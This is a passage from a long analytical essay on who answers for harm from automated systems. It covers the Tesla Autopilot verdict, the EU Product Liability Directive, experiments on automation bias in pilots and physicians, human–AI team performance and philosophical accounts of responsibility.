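Her family and Angulo said that the car was defective because it lacked three features. One would have kept drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, another would have used a camera to check that they were paying attention, and the third would have braked for hazards outside the lane. In its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supports Tesla's appeal, replies that no car in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It adds that a car that braked for more hazards would also brake for imaginary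 ones, risking a rear-end collision. That is a reasonable objection to the braking feature, but a much weaker one to keeping Autopilot off roads that the manual already ruled out.

In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. *Tesla Argues It Deserves a New Florida Trial* notes that McGee had already settled with the victims, so only Tesla was on trial. The jurors put the victims' losses at about $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $42.6 million. They also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages.

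The trial judge refused Tesla's request to set the verdict aside in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to reverse the judgment, or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $128 million. The appeal is apparently still pending.

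The compensation and the punitive damages have different purposes. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), another of Tesla's supporters, points out that the victims' lawyers tried the case only on strict liability. Under that rule, a jury can order compensation for harm caused by a defective product without blaming its maker for carelessness. Punitive damages do involve blame, and in Florida they require clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. The Foundation wants the court to cancel them, partly because the jury made no specific findings about Tesla's moral culpability. Someone who thinks that Tesla behaved badly also has reason to be dissatisfied, because the jury condemned the company without explaining which of its decisions were wrong or who made them.

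The percentages can also mislead. A court has to divide the damages into shares that add up to 100%, but one party's blame doesn't reduce the other's. McGee is no less to blame for taking his eyes off the road because Tesla let him use Autopilot there, and his recklessness doesn't make Tesla's decision any better. Before the trial, Cooper and colleagues named Tesla as a company that had treated "the human user as scapegoat". The verdict is some evidence that jurors can avoid scapegoating the user, since this jury blamed McGee for most of the crash and still held Tesla liable.

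Most such disputes never reach a verdict. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) describes how Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez died in California in 2023 when his Model S hit a fire truck at about 70 mph with Autopilot on. The lawsuit alleged that Tesla had misled him about what Autopilot could do, and Tesla said he had ignored its warnings. Tesla settled before trial on confidential terms. Cooper and colleagues distinguish liable parties, who compensate the victims, from accountable ones, who step forward to answer for the harm. A confidential settlement can compensate victims without anyone publicly answering for the harm.

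### When there is no defect

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes it easier to get compensation for harm from software. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Claimants don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but they must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. EU countries must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that go on the market after that date.

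An opaque program could make this impossible, so the Directive helps claimants. Once they have made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer doesn't comply. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, claimants need only show that the product was probably defective, or that the defect probably caused the damage, and the court must presume so unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. In the sub-postmasters' cases, by contrast, the presumption was that the computer system had worked properly.

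The Directive also protects victims by preventing a manufacturer from reducing what it owes them because someone else contributed to the harm. Under that rule, Tesla would have owed the victims the whole $129 million, less anything they had already received, and would have had to seek McGee's share from him.

But the parents of the baby with brain damage might get nothing. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If the supplier promised that the alarm would catch 90% of infections, and it does, missing one probably doesn't make it defective. The presumptions don't help either, because the parents' difficulty isn't a lack of proof. Parents would have a strong claim if their baby suffered the same injury because a faulty sensor made the alarm miss far more infections than promised.

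The Directive is also limited to death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, so a woman whose bank wrongly refuses her a loan can't use it to recover what the refusal cost her. Manufacturers normally have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

### Who should pay, and who should explain?

A government could go further and make suppliers pay for the harm from every miss, whether or not the alarm was defective. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for a range of harms to which many people contribute, because it moves the cost of bad luck from the victims to the people best able to prevent the harm. Suppose that a tenth of missed infections cause lasting damage and that each affected child needs care worth €1 million. In 100,000 babies, the alarm would miss 200 infections and 20 children would be harmed, costing the supplier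 €20 million, or €200 per baby. If a €5 million improvement could prevent half of that damage, it would reduce the supplier's liability by €10 million, so the supplier would have a strong reason to make it.

Hospitals usually pay for physicians' misses only when the physicians were careless. Without the alarm, physicians would miss 300 infections and 30 children would suffer lasting damage. If only the 60 careless misses led to compensation, the hospitals would pay for about 6 of those children, or €60 per baby. A supplier that passed on its compensation costs would make the alarm look €140 per baby more expensive, and some hospitals might reject it even though it would spare 10 children lasting damage. Tesla's supporters similarly argue that large awards will keep safer technology off the market. This argument is stronger against paying for every miss than against paying for defects.

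A public fund could avoid this problem by compensating every family the same way, whether a physician or an alarm missed the infection. Matthias notes that taxes and insurance already spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. But a fund would give the supplier less reason to improve the alarm, unless the supplier's contributions depended on its record. It also wouldn't oblige anyone to talk to the parents.

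Some philosophers suggest that a person could fill the gap by *taking* responsibility. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens (2015) propose that a military commander should agree in advance to accept blame and punishment for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Maximilian Kiener (2022) rejects this and suggests that people can instead take on the duty to answer for a harm after it has happened. His version is more plausible, because a physician can't make herself guilty by volunteering, just as an innocent man can't by confessing, but she can commit herself to explaining what happened, apologising and helping the family.

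There is something admirable about people who take responsibility for harm that wasn't their fault. Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would think less of him if he felt no worse about it than a bystander. But if accountability depends on volunteers, the wrong people will volunteer. A conscientious nurse may come forward and take the blame for the algorithm's error, while the supplier's lawyers advise its managers to keep quiet.

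Before anyone switches the alarm on, a hospital can name a person accountable for the decision to use it, so that it doesn't have to rely on someone volunteering. One precedent is the set of rules that has made named senior managers at British banks accountable for particular areas since 2016. The named person wouldn't be to blame for every miss, but would have to explain why the hospital uses the alarm, what it knew about the alarm's errors, who chose the cut-off and what the hospital does after a miss. Cooper and colleagues allow for this kind of role when they say that accountable people need not have caused the harm, but may hold a position from which they can explain it.

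Naming an owner is useless if she can't see the logs, question the supplier or switch off the alarm, because she will only take the blame for failures she had little power to prevent. Suppose she learns that five of the last six misses happened in cots with a new sensor. If she can take those cots out of use that afternoon, it is fair to ask her why she didn't. If she has to wait three months for a committee to decide, the committee should explain the delay to the parents.

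Someone at the supplier needs to be accountable too, because the hospital can't explain choices it didn't make. The contract could name that person and require them to answer the hospital's questions about training data, known errors and changes to the program. The parents would still deal with one person at the hospital, who would have to get those answers for them. If nobody knows why the alarm was silent that night, she could tell them so, which a supplier with a 90% record to defend might be slow to admit.

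## Automation bias and the experiments on it

The hospital's accountable manager can take a faulty alarm out of use, but on an ordinary night the babies' safety depends on whether the nurse and the physician look for signs of infection themselves. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have studied how people work with a machine that is usually right. People often look less carefully than they would without it.

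*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on automated advice, or its absence, instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. It leads to errors of *commission*, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of *omission*, in which they miss something because the machine didn't flag it. For example, a physician might treat a healthy baby after a false warning, overlooking the normal blood test in the chart, or a nurse might miss a baby's fever because no alarm sounded.

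In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) describe an early example of an error of commission in a flight simulator. In a 1992 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots who used it, 75% shut down the good engine, compared with 25% of those with a traditional checklist. Errors also rose in medicine when Lyell and colleagues gave 120 final-year medical students prescribing software that gave wrong advice. Compared with having no advice, errors of omission in simple cases rose by 33.3% and errors of commission by 65.8%.

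Automation *complacency* is slightly different. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, defines it as the tendency to monitor automated systems poorly, especially highly reliable ones. A nurse who has stopped checking on babies the alarm hasn't flagged is complacent even on a night when the alarm misses nothing. Automation bias concerns what she concludes about a particular baby. The two overlap because complacency often causes errors of omission.

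Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, people follow the machine without consulting evidence they could easily check, which is close to complacency and may be negligent. In the strong form, they have seen the contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway. Neither term applies to a nurse with an impossible workload, because she has no time to look at the evidence.

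### When is following wrong advice a bias?

Suppose an algorithm answers a yes-or-no question correctly 95% of the time, a physician answers it correctly 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 10,000 cases, the algorithm is right and the physician wrong 1,425 times (0.95 × 0.15 × 10,000). The physician is right and the algorithm wrong 425 times (0.05 × 0.85 × 10,000). They therefore disagree 1,850 times, and the algorithm is right in about 77% of those disagreements.

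A physician who knows only this should follow the algorithm whenever it disagrees with her. She will then be right 9,500 times instead of 8,500, but in 425 cases she will replace a correct answer with a wrong one. An experimenter who looked only at those 425 cases would see her abandon a correct judgement every time, although she is using the best policy available to her.

People and algorithms find some of the same cases hard, so in practice their errors are rarely independent. The formal model in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) therefore includes the correlation between their errors. Here the correlation hardly affects what the physician should do. If she and the algorithm were never wrong about the same case, the algorithm would still be right in 75% of their disagreements, and this percentage rises as they have more errors in common.

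The physician shouldn't ignore evidence that this case is different. Suppose a sensor is loose in 40% of the disagreements where the algorithm is wrong and in 5% of those where it is right. Then the sensor is loose in 170 disagreements where the algorithm is wrong and about 71 where it is right, so the algorithm is right in only about 30% of the disagreements with a loose sensor. A physician who checks the sensor, trusts herself when it is loose, and otherwise follows the algorithm will get about 99 more cases right than one who always follows the algorithm. A physician shows automation bias if she never looks at a sensor beside her, or if she sees that it is loose and follows the algorithm anyway.

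Jovchevski and colleagues consider the objection that people who give up their own judgement may be deferring sensibly because they lack confidence in it. They reply with the example of a loan officer who tentatively judges an applicant creditworthy. The officer knows that the bank's scoring system has little data on people with irregular incomes like this applicant's, but he accepts its "high risk" label because the system has usually worked well for him. They are right to call him biased, because he ignored something he knew about this case.

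Jovchevski and colleagues are less convincing about an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue. In 67 of 560 estimates with AI help, a pathologist adopted advice that contradicted his or her own assessment. This improved 29 estimates and made 38 correct ones wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as strong automation bias, but some of them may have resulted from a sensible policy, like the physician's 425. The proportion of estimates made worse is more worrying. If the AI had been right in 77% of disagreements, the pathologists should have improved about 52 of the 67. Either it was right less often than that, or they followed it in the wrong cases.

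In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) offer a way to separate these faults. They measure reliance by how often a person follows the algorithm when the two disagree. A person can lose accuracy by following it too often or too rarely, or by following it in the wrong cases. Suppose the physician followed her algorithm in 77% of disagreements, chosen at random. She would be right in about 65% of disagreements (0.77 × 0.77 + 0.23 × 0.23), compared with 77% if she always followed it.

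An experiment can show that people are biased only if they had enough information to do better. Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast predicted rain hasn't made a mistake if the day stays dry. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, examined 39 studies that reported flaws in how people use AI advice. Only 10 gave participants, in at least one condition, enough information for a perfectly rational person to work out the best response.

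### The errors that a good aid adds

An older set of experiments comes closer to this standard because the participants knew which source to believe. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes 80 students who steered a simulated aircraft while watching a map and four gauges. They had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Some students had a monitoring aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding to them. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions six times. Skitka had told these students that the aid was fallible but the gauges and map were always right.

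Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, while those without it missed 0.18. The students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although their instruments contradicted every one. Yet they did better overall, averaging 88.7 correct responses compared with 83.7 for the other group. They gained about 11 correct responses when the aid was right and lost about 6 when it was wrong.

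The aid is worth having if only the total matters, but people did worse with it mostly on events that they had no trouble noticing without it. Likewise, when the alarm misses a baby's infection, that infection may be one that the nurse would have noticed before the ward had an alarm, and the ward's better average won't be much comfort to the parents.

The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Errors were more common among students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the instruments. In a follow-up study, Skitka gave 70 students a written story in which a computer and the gauges disagreed about which of an aircraft's engines had failed, and told them how often each source was correct. These students showed no general preference for the computer and mostly chose the more reliable source. Skitka concluded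 that people usually follow wrong instructions because they don't check the other source, rather than because they check it and discount it. But people do sometimes discount it, as the pathologists show. The written task was also easier than the original one, because students compared two percentages on paper instead of watching four gauges while steering.

Steady reliability seems to make people watch less closely. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had participants carry out flight tasks while an automated system looked for engine faults. Participants whose system had constant reliability caught about a third of its failures, while those whose system alternated between high and low reliability caught about four fifths. When people only had to monitor the engines, they caught failures very well whether or not the reliability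 varied.

That is bad news for the ward, where nurses have plenty of other work and the alarm behaves much the same every night. Watching a reliable machine less closely can also be sensible. If examining a baby takes two minutes, nurses will spend about 31 hours on the 933 babies for whom the alarm is silent, to find at most 2 infections. A hospital may well think this worthwhile, but a nurse with other babies to feed may understandably start to hurry.

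### Does accountability make people check?

The two best-known experiments disagree about whether holding people accountable for the result reduces automation bias. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed or misled them. Holding some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who said they *felt* accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. More experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission. Pilots also tended to remember seeing cues they had expected but that were not there.

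Two years later, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* that students did make fewer errors of omission and commission when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

The difference may be due to the participants. Pilots are already accountable for their flying every working day, so an experimenter can add little accountability, while a student taking part for course credit may not care much about a simulated engine until someone demands an explanation. The result about felt accountability is also only a correlation. Careful pilots may both check more and describe themselves as accountable. If so, persuading a careless nurse that she is accountable wouldn't make her careful.

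Telling people how the machine can fail looks more promising. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), people selected job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Participants told about possible system errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly, but those told about their own responsibility for the decision did not.

Another of Skitka's experiments supports the same conclusion. In it, 144 students worked alone or in pairs with the same kind of fallible aid. Students who learned about errors of omission and commission, and how to avoid them, followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those who learned only that they could check the aid. Telling students that they must check it made no significant difference, and neither did adding a second crew member or displaying the word "Verify" on the screen. None of these measures, including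 the training, reduced errors of omission.

So the hospital still needs someone who can explain its decisions to parents, but it shouldn't expect appointing them to make nurses more vigilant. Showing nurses some infections the alarm has missed would probably do more to stop them from accepting its outputs unchecked. For errors of omission, a fixed schedule of examinations is safer than relying on anyone to stay alert.

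### Physicians and planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested whether training protects physicians from automation bias. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unchanged, and the rest received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

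Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in gave the first group an average score of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second group 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the second group must have averaged about 62% on the other three.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that bad information from any source lowers a physician's score. Qazi's trial can't settle this objection, because nobody received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. *Do as AI say* (2021) did compare advice labelled as human with advice labelled as AI, although human experts had written all of it. The advice concerned a set of chest X-rays. Wrong advice made physicians less accurate under either label, though they judged only eight cases. According to *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as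 Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), physicians on an internal medicine faculty also adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they thought a person or an AI had made them.

One experiment outside medicine did find that the label on advice matters. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a game by Klingbeil and colleagues in which players used another person's record to judge whether that person would cooperate. Among players who thought the other person very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% cooperated when they received advice to do so that was labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect.

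The objection therefore seems largely right for physicians. They treat a program's advice much as they would a consultant's, and the effect in Qazi's trial may have little to do with automation. Bad advice from a program can still do more damage than bad advice from a consultant, because it may reach thousands of physicians.

Another limit of the trial is that the second group's advice was wrong in half of its cases, far too often for a reliable program. The result indicates how badly an error can mislead a physician, but not how much harm a good program would do. Suppose a program is wrong in 5% of cases, and each error lowers the physician's score on that case by about 23 points, as the estimate of 62% implies. Her average would fall by only about 1.2 points. Good advice in the other cases could easily make up for this, but the trial can't show how much it would help, because no group worked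 without AI. However, a physician who meets an error only once in 20 cases may be less likely to notice it.

Vicente and Matute used a more accurate system in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023). Their imaginary AI classified 50 of 60 simulated tissue samples correctly but was always wrong about one kind, although participants could see the evidence against its answers. People who received its advice made more mistakes on those samples than people who didn't, and continued to do so after the advice stopped. *From model failure to system harm* cites a much larger study of 457 clinicians, in which a systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Adding image-based explanations did not significantly reduce this effect.

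Warnings about particular recommendations may work better than explanations. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 trained physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. Some also saw the program's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a score and traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than those without the cues, although the margin of error runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

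The trial doesn't reveal whether the general figure or the traffic light made the difference. It also gave the traffic light an easy job. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones:

| Share of advice that is wrong | Red lights for wrong advice (per 1,000 cases) | Red lights for right advice | Red lights that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the trial | 400 | 50 | 89% |
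| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |

Physicians who found that most red lights were false alarms might start to ignore them. A green light could be more dangerous, because if the three models make the same mistake as the chatbot, the light will be green for wrong advice. A physician who has learned to rely on the light may then check the advice less than she would have without it.

### A useless label

Qazi's physicians had to spot errors using their medical knowledge, whereas those in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) could learn from experience that an AI was useless. The paper reports two online experiments, with 105 and 118 people who said they worked as doctors. Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with an imaginary disease. An AI had labelled half of them "highly sensitive" to a new drug and the other half "lowly sensitive", but the labels had nothing to do with the drug's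 effect. The physician chose whether to treat each patient and then learned whether the patient recovered.

In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. Physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled "highly sensitive" but only 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but they gave 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

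In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0. Physicians rated the drug 67.6 for "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others.

In the first experiment, physicians treated more of the patients labelled "highly sensitive", so about 65% of those patients recovered, compared with about 48% of the others. A physician who noticed only who recovered would think the AI was doing well. To discover the mistake, she would have had to compare the treated patients in the two groups. Physicians in the second experiment didn't have this excuse, because both groups recovered equally often. The average physician left about 25 of the 60 patients untreated and could have noticed that most of them recovered anyway.

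Vinas and colleagues admit that their results can't fully separate bias from sensible deference. They hadn't told the physicians whether anyone had tested the AI, and physicians learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. With an unfamiliar disease, it was reasonable to start by assuming the labels meant something. But this justifies the decisions to treat better than it justifies the final ratings, because anyone who rates a drug after seeing 60 patients should take into account what happened to them.

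### Ignoring good advice

People also make the opposite mistake of trusting an algorithm too little. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make errors became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. If the physician who is right 85% of the time always trusted herself over her algorithm, which is right 95% of the time, she would make 1,500 mistakes in 10,000 cases instead of 500.

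People who dislike an algorithm may still follow it. In *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* (2023), psychiatrists preferred information they thought a person had produced, and they rated incorrect information lower. But in an earlier study it cites, psychiatrists found incorrect recommendations less useful and still made less accurate treatment decisions after seeing them. So a survey in which staff express doubts about an alarm is poor evidence that they will catch its mistakes.

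The largest body of evidence on human–AI teams is *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis of 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. AI agents did nearly all of the work, from finding papers to extracting numbers, with small human checks. The researchers report that people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized improvement. But in the 171 results that also covered AI alone, teams did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

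The same researchers had found much the same pattern in 2024 with mostly older kinds of AI. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the teams in that earlier work did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone when the people were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In face matching, where people decide whether two photographs show the same person, *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) reports that people with AI help did not beat the AI's own accuracy in any of the earlier studies it discusses.

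People who can't tell which of an AI's answers are good will reject some good advice and accept some bad. They can therefore rely on the AI both too little and too much in the same experiment, and urging them to trust it more or less won't solve the problem. A team that does worse than its AI alone seems to rely on it too little, yet Guo and colleagues point out that researchers often trace the loss to people accepting wrong advice, which looks like relying on it too much.

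These averages don't settle whether the ward should keep its physicians in charge. The experiments cover very different tasks and measures, and only a small minority of the results in the new meta-analysis include AI alone. Some of the poor results may also come from how researchers designed the experiments. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 had told any participants whether their answers were correct. When participants got both explanations and this feedback, teams tended to do slightly better than their better member alone, by 0.30 standard deviations, though the range includes zero. When participants got explanations but no feedback, teams did worse than their better member, by 0.31 standard deviations.

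Berger and colleagues admit that this is only a correlation, since none of the 74 studies compared people with and without feedback. The physicians in Vinas's experiments received feedback after every patient and still misjudged the drug, so feedback probably helps only if people can see what it implies. A physician who sees one blood culture at a time may never notice a pattern. The ward could make patterns easier to see by reviewing the month's warnings and missed infections together.

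Dividing the work may help too. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this is also a correlation. On the ward, the alarm could track heart rate and temperature through the night while nurses looked for things it doesn't measure, such as a change in a baby's colour or feeding. The nurse would then have her own evidence when her assessment differed from the alarm's output.

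### The reliability of a person with an algorithm

If a belief is justified only when the process behind it is reliable, and that process includes the reader, as Schmidt and Blatt argue, then these experiments bear directly on justification. The team was right 69% of the time, and its AI 73%. Citing the AI's 73% in support of the team's answers would overstate their reliability. So a certifier would have to test physicians and the sepsis alarm together, on cases that include the alarm's mistakes at a realistic rate.

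Even a good success rate for the pair might not justify every belief. Under Goldman's 1979 theory, a reliable process does not justify a belief if the person had another reliable process available that, had she used it as well, would have led her not to hold the belief. Skitka's students were more often right with the aid than without it, so a simple reliabilist might say that it improved their justification for every belief. But when a student believed a false announcement about a gauge, she could have looked at the gauge itself, which was on the screen and always right. By Goldman's condition, the aid's good record didn't justify believing the announcement.

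This condition lets reliabilists explain what is wrong with automation bias without condemning all deference to machines. A physician who follows her 95% reliable algorithm in a disagreement, and has no way to find out more, may be justified even when she turns out to be wrong. She isn't justified if a loose sensor that would have changed her mind was in plain view. Cases are harder when a check is possible but slow. If a nurse has 90 seconds for each baby, a ten-minute examination is hardly available to her.

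The physician's reasons for trusting the alarm also matter. In *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, Ríos-Díaz (2026) asked 275 Spanish health professionals to rate 16 imaginary clinical AI scenarios. A familiar interface raised trust about seven times as much as high stated accuracy did, and colleagues' agreement had nearly as large an effect as the interface. The participants rated short descriptions, so their answers may not predict what people do on a ward. But someone who trusts an alarm mainly because the screen looks familiar, much like the colleague who believes the alarm because it hangs on the wall, would trust a much worse one with the same screen.

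Giving her the alarm's overall accuracy may not help. In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Ning Wang (2026) describes an experiment with 272 participants that compared five ways of telling people how well an AI performs. Showing participants how the AI had performed on similar earlier cases improved their decisions, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. Stating its overall accuracy did not. Participants who decided better did not report understanding the system any better, which fits Durán's view that people can use an opaque algorithm well if they have the right evidence about its reliability. The alarm's display could show, next to each warning, how often warnings about babies of that size had been true. For the smallest babies, that would be about 67%, compared with 27% for the ward overall.

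## Whether a person who defers is still deciding

Suppose the hospital adds that figure to the display. The physician sees that 67% of warnings about babies this small have been true, and orders antibiotics without examining the baby. Her name is on the order, but if she would have signed whatever the alarm indicated, the hospital could have connected the alarm directly to the pharmacy with the same result. In that case, it is unclear in what sense she decided anything.

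Philosophers disagree about what it takes to be an agent, someone who acts on her own decisions. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that a person is responsible for an action if it came from a process that responds to reasons and that she has made her own. Others add that she must have been able to do otherwise.

### Three physicians, one order

Suppose the alarm goes off on three wards, and the physician on each orders antibiotics. Ruth approves every order the alarm prompts, usually without reading it. Omar has studied the alarm's test record, compared the harm of a missed infection with that of needless treatment, and decided to treat after every warning unless a sensor is loose or the baby has just had surgery. He reviews this policy each month. Lena examines each baby and reads the blood results before she decides.

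We can tell who is *responding to reasons* by asking what each of them would have done if the sensor had been loose. Ruth would still have ordered antibiotics. Lena would have noticed the sensor, and so would Omar, because his policy tells him to look. Omar spends hardly more time on each warning than Ruth does, so time is a poor guide to whether someone is deciding. Even with her examinations, Lena would not be deciding if she always followed the alarm regardless of what she found.

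All three *could have done otherwise*, at least formally. But if Ruth's manager reprimands anyone who departs from the alarm, she has less of a choice than the form suggests. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that people can be responsible even without this ability. Suppose the hospital's software would have ordered the antibiotics if Lena had not, and she doesn't know this. She could not have kept the baby off antibiotics, but she examined the baby and made up her mind, so the decision still seems to be hers. Even if Frankfurt is right, the ability to do otherwise matters to the baby, because nobody can stop the alarm's mistakes if refusals have no effect.

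*Owning* a decision means treating it as one's own and being ready to defend it. Omar can tell the parents why he treats after such warnings, while Ruth can only tell them what the alarm did. *Rethinking personhood and agency* warns that people who see a program as the real decider may excuse a bad outcome by saying "the system decided".

That shouldn't do much to excuse Ruth. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but he is still responsible because he chose to drive drunk. Ruth likewise chose to stop looking, and she can answer for that choice even if she made no real decision about this baby. It would be different if she had 60 orders to approve in an hour and no way to get help.

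Omar, too, decided only how to respond to warnings in general, not what to do about this baby. Much of good medicine works this way. Physicians routinely give newborns vitamin K to prevent bleeding, and nobody thinks they have stopped deciding because they don't deliberate afresh over each child. Deciding by a general rule is more open to objection in court. If a judge adds a year to every sentence when the risk score is high, a prisoner can fairly complain that the judge decided what to do about high scores without deciding about him.

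Omar's policy also has to stay his own. If he adopted it in January but by December would not notice that the ward had started admitting much smaller babies, he would be closer to Ruth.

### Measuring the human share

Engineers have tried to measure how much a person adds to a decision that she makes with a machine. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define a person's causal responsibility as the share of uncertainty about the final action that remains once the machine's part is known. If X is the action and Y is the machine's output, the share is

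H(X | Y) / H(X)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a choice between two actions with probabilities p and 1 − p, it is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This equals 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 if the result is certain.

Suppose an algorithm recommends treating half the patients, and a physician follows 90% of its recommendations, whichever way they go. She then treats half the patients too, so someone who doesn't know the recommendation has 1 bit of uncertainty about what she will do. Someone who does know it can predict her action with 90% confidence, which leaves −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. Her share is therefore 0.47. Other habits give these results:

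| What the physician does | Her share |
|---|---|
| Follows every recommendation | 0 |
| Follows 99% of them | 0.08 |
| Follows 90% of them | 0.47 |
| Ignores them and tosses a coin | 1 |
| Does the opposite every time | 0 |

The last two rows show that the measure is unrelated to how well someone decides. A physician who tosses a coin gets the highest possible score. If Lena examined every patient carefully and agreed with the algorithm each time, she would score 0, the same as Ruth.

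The measure is more useful for predicting what a person can add to a good machine. Douer and Meyer model a weapon system that classifies what it detects as targets or non-targets, with an operator who makes the final decision. They assume the operator is perfectly rational and has some information the machine lacks. If the machine is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from non-targets, her share falls below 20%. They conclude that demands to keep a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile".

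Her share rises again if she and the machine's designers disagree about which mistakes are worse. In one example, the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, but her share still reaches 40% to 50% when their thresholds for firing are very different. So a physician who can't improve on the alarm's estimate of the chance of infection may still contribute a lot if the developer's cut-off doesn't suit her patients.

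### The cheese factory

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the measure to an Israeli dairy. When a sensor indicates that one of the dairy's 30 milk containers is empty, the control-room operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor fails and reports a full container as empty. If the operator responds by pressing the button, he ruins the milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels. He can check first by walking to the container and climbing a ladder, which costs 750 shekels in lost production if the alert was correct.

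The dairy gets about 3,900 alerts a month, and only one is false. Checking them all would cost about 2.9 million shekels a month and save 5,040. The operators think they can tell whether a container is empty about 90% of the time without the sensor. But even when an operator suspects that an alert is wrong, the alert has a 99.8% chance of being right. He should therefore always press the button, and his share of causal responsibility is zero.

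The researchers then asked five people at the dairy about an operator who had flushed a full container. The control-room operator among them thought the man had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor, the quality manager, the finance chief and a production worker all held him fully responsible.

The supervisor had a reason to complain, because in the story he had filled that container half an hour earlier and the operator could have called him. But if the operator called after every alert, each call would save only about 1.3 shekels on average, which is probably less than a minute of two people's time is worth. If the operator called only when he suspected a mistake, each call would save about 11 shekels and might be worthwhile. So the complaint is fair if the operator had any suspicion, but otherwise it looks like hindsight.

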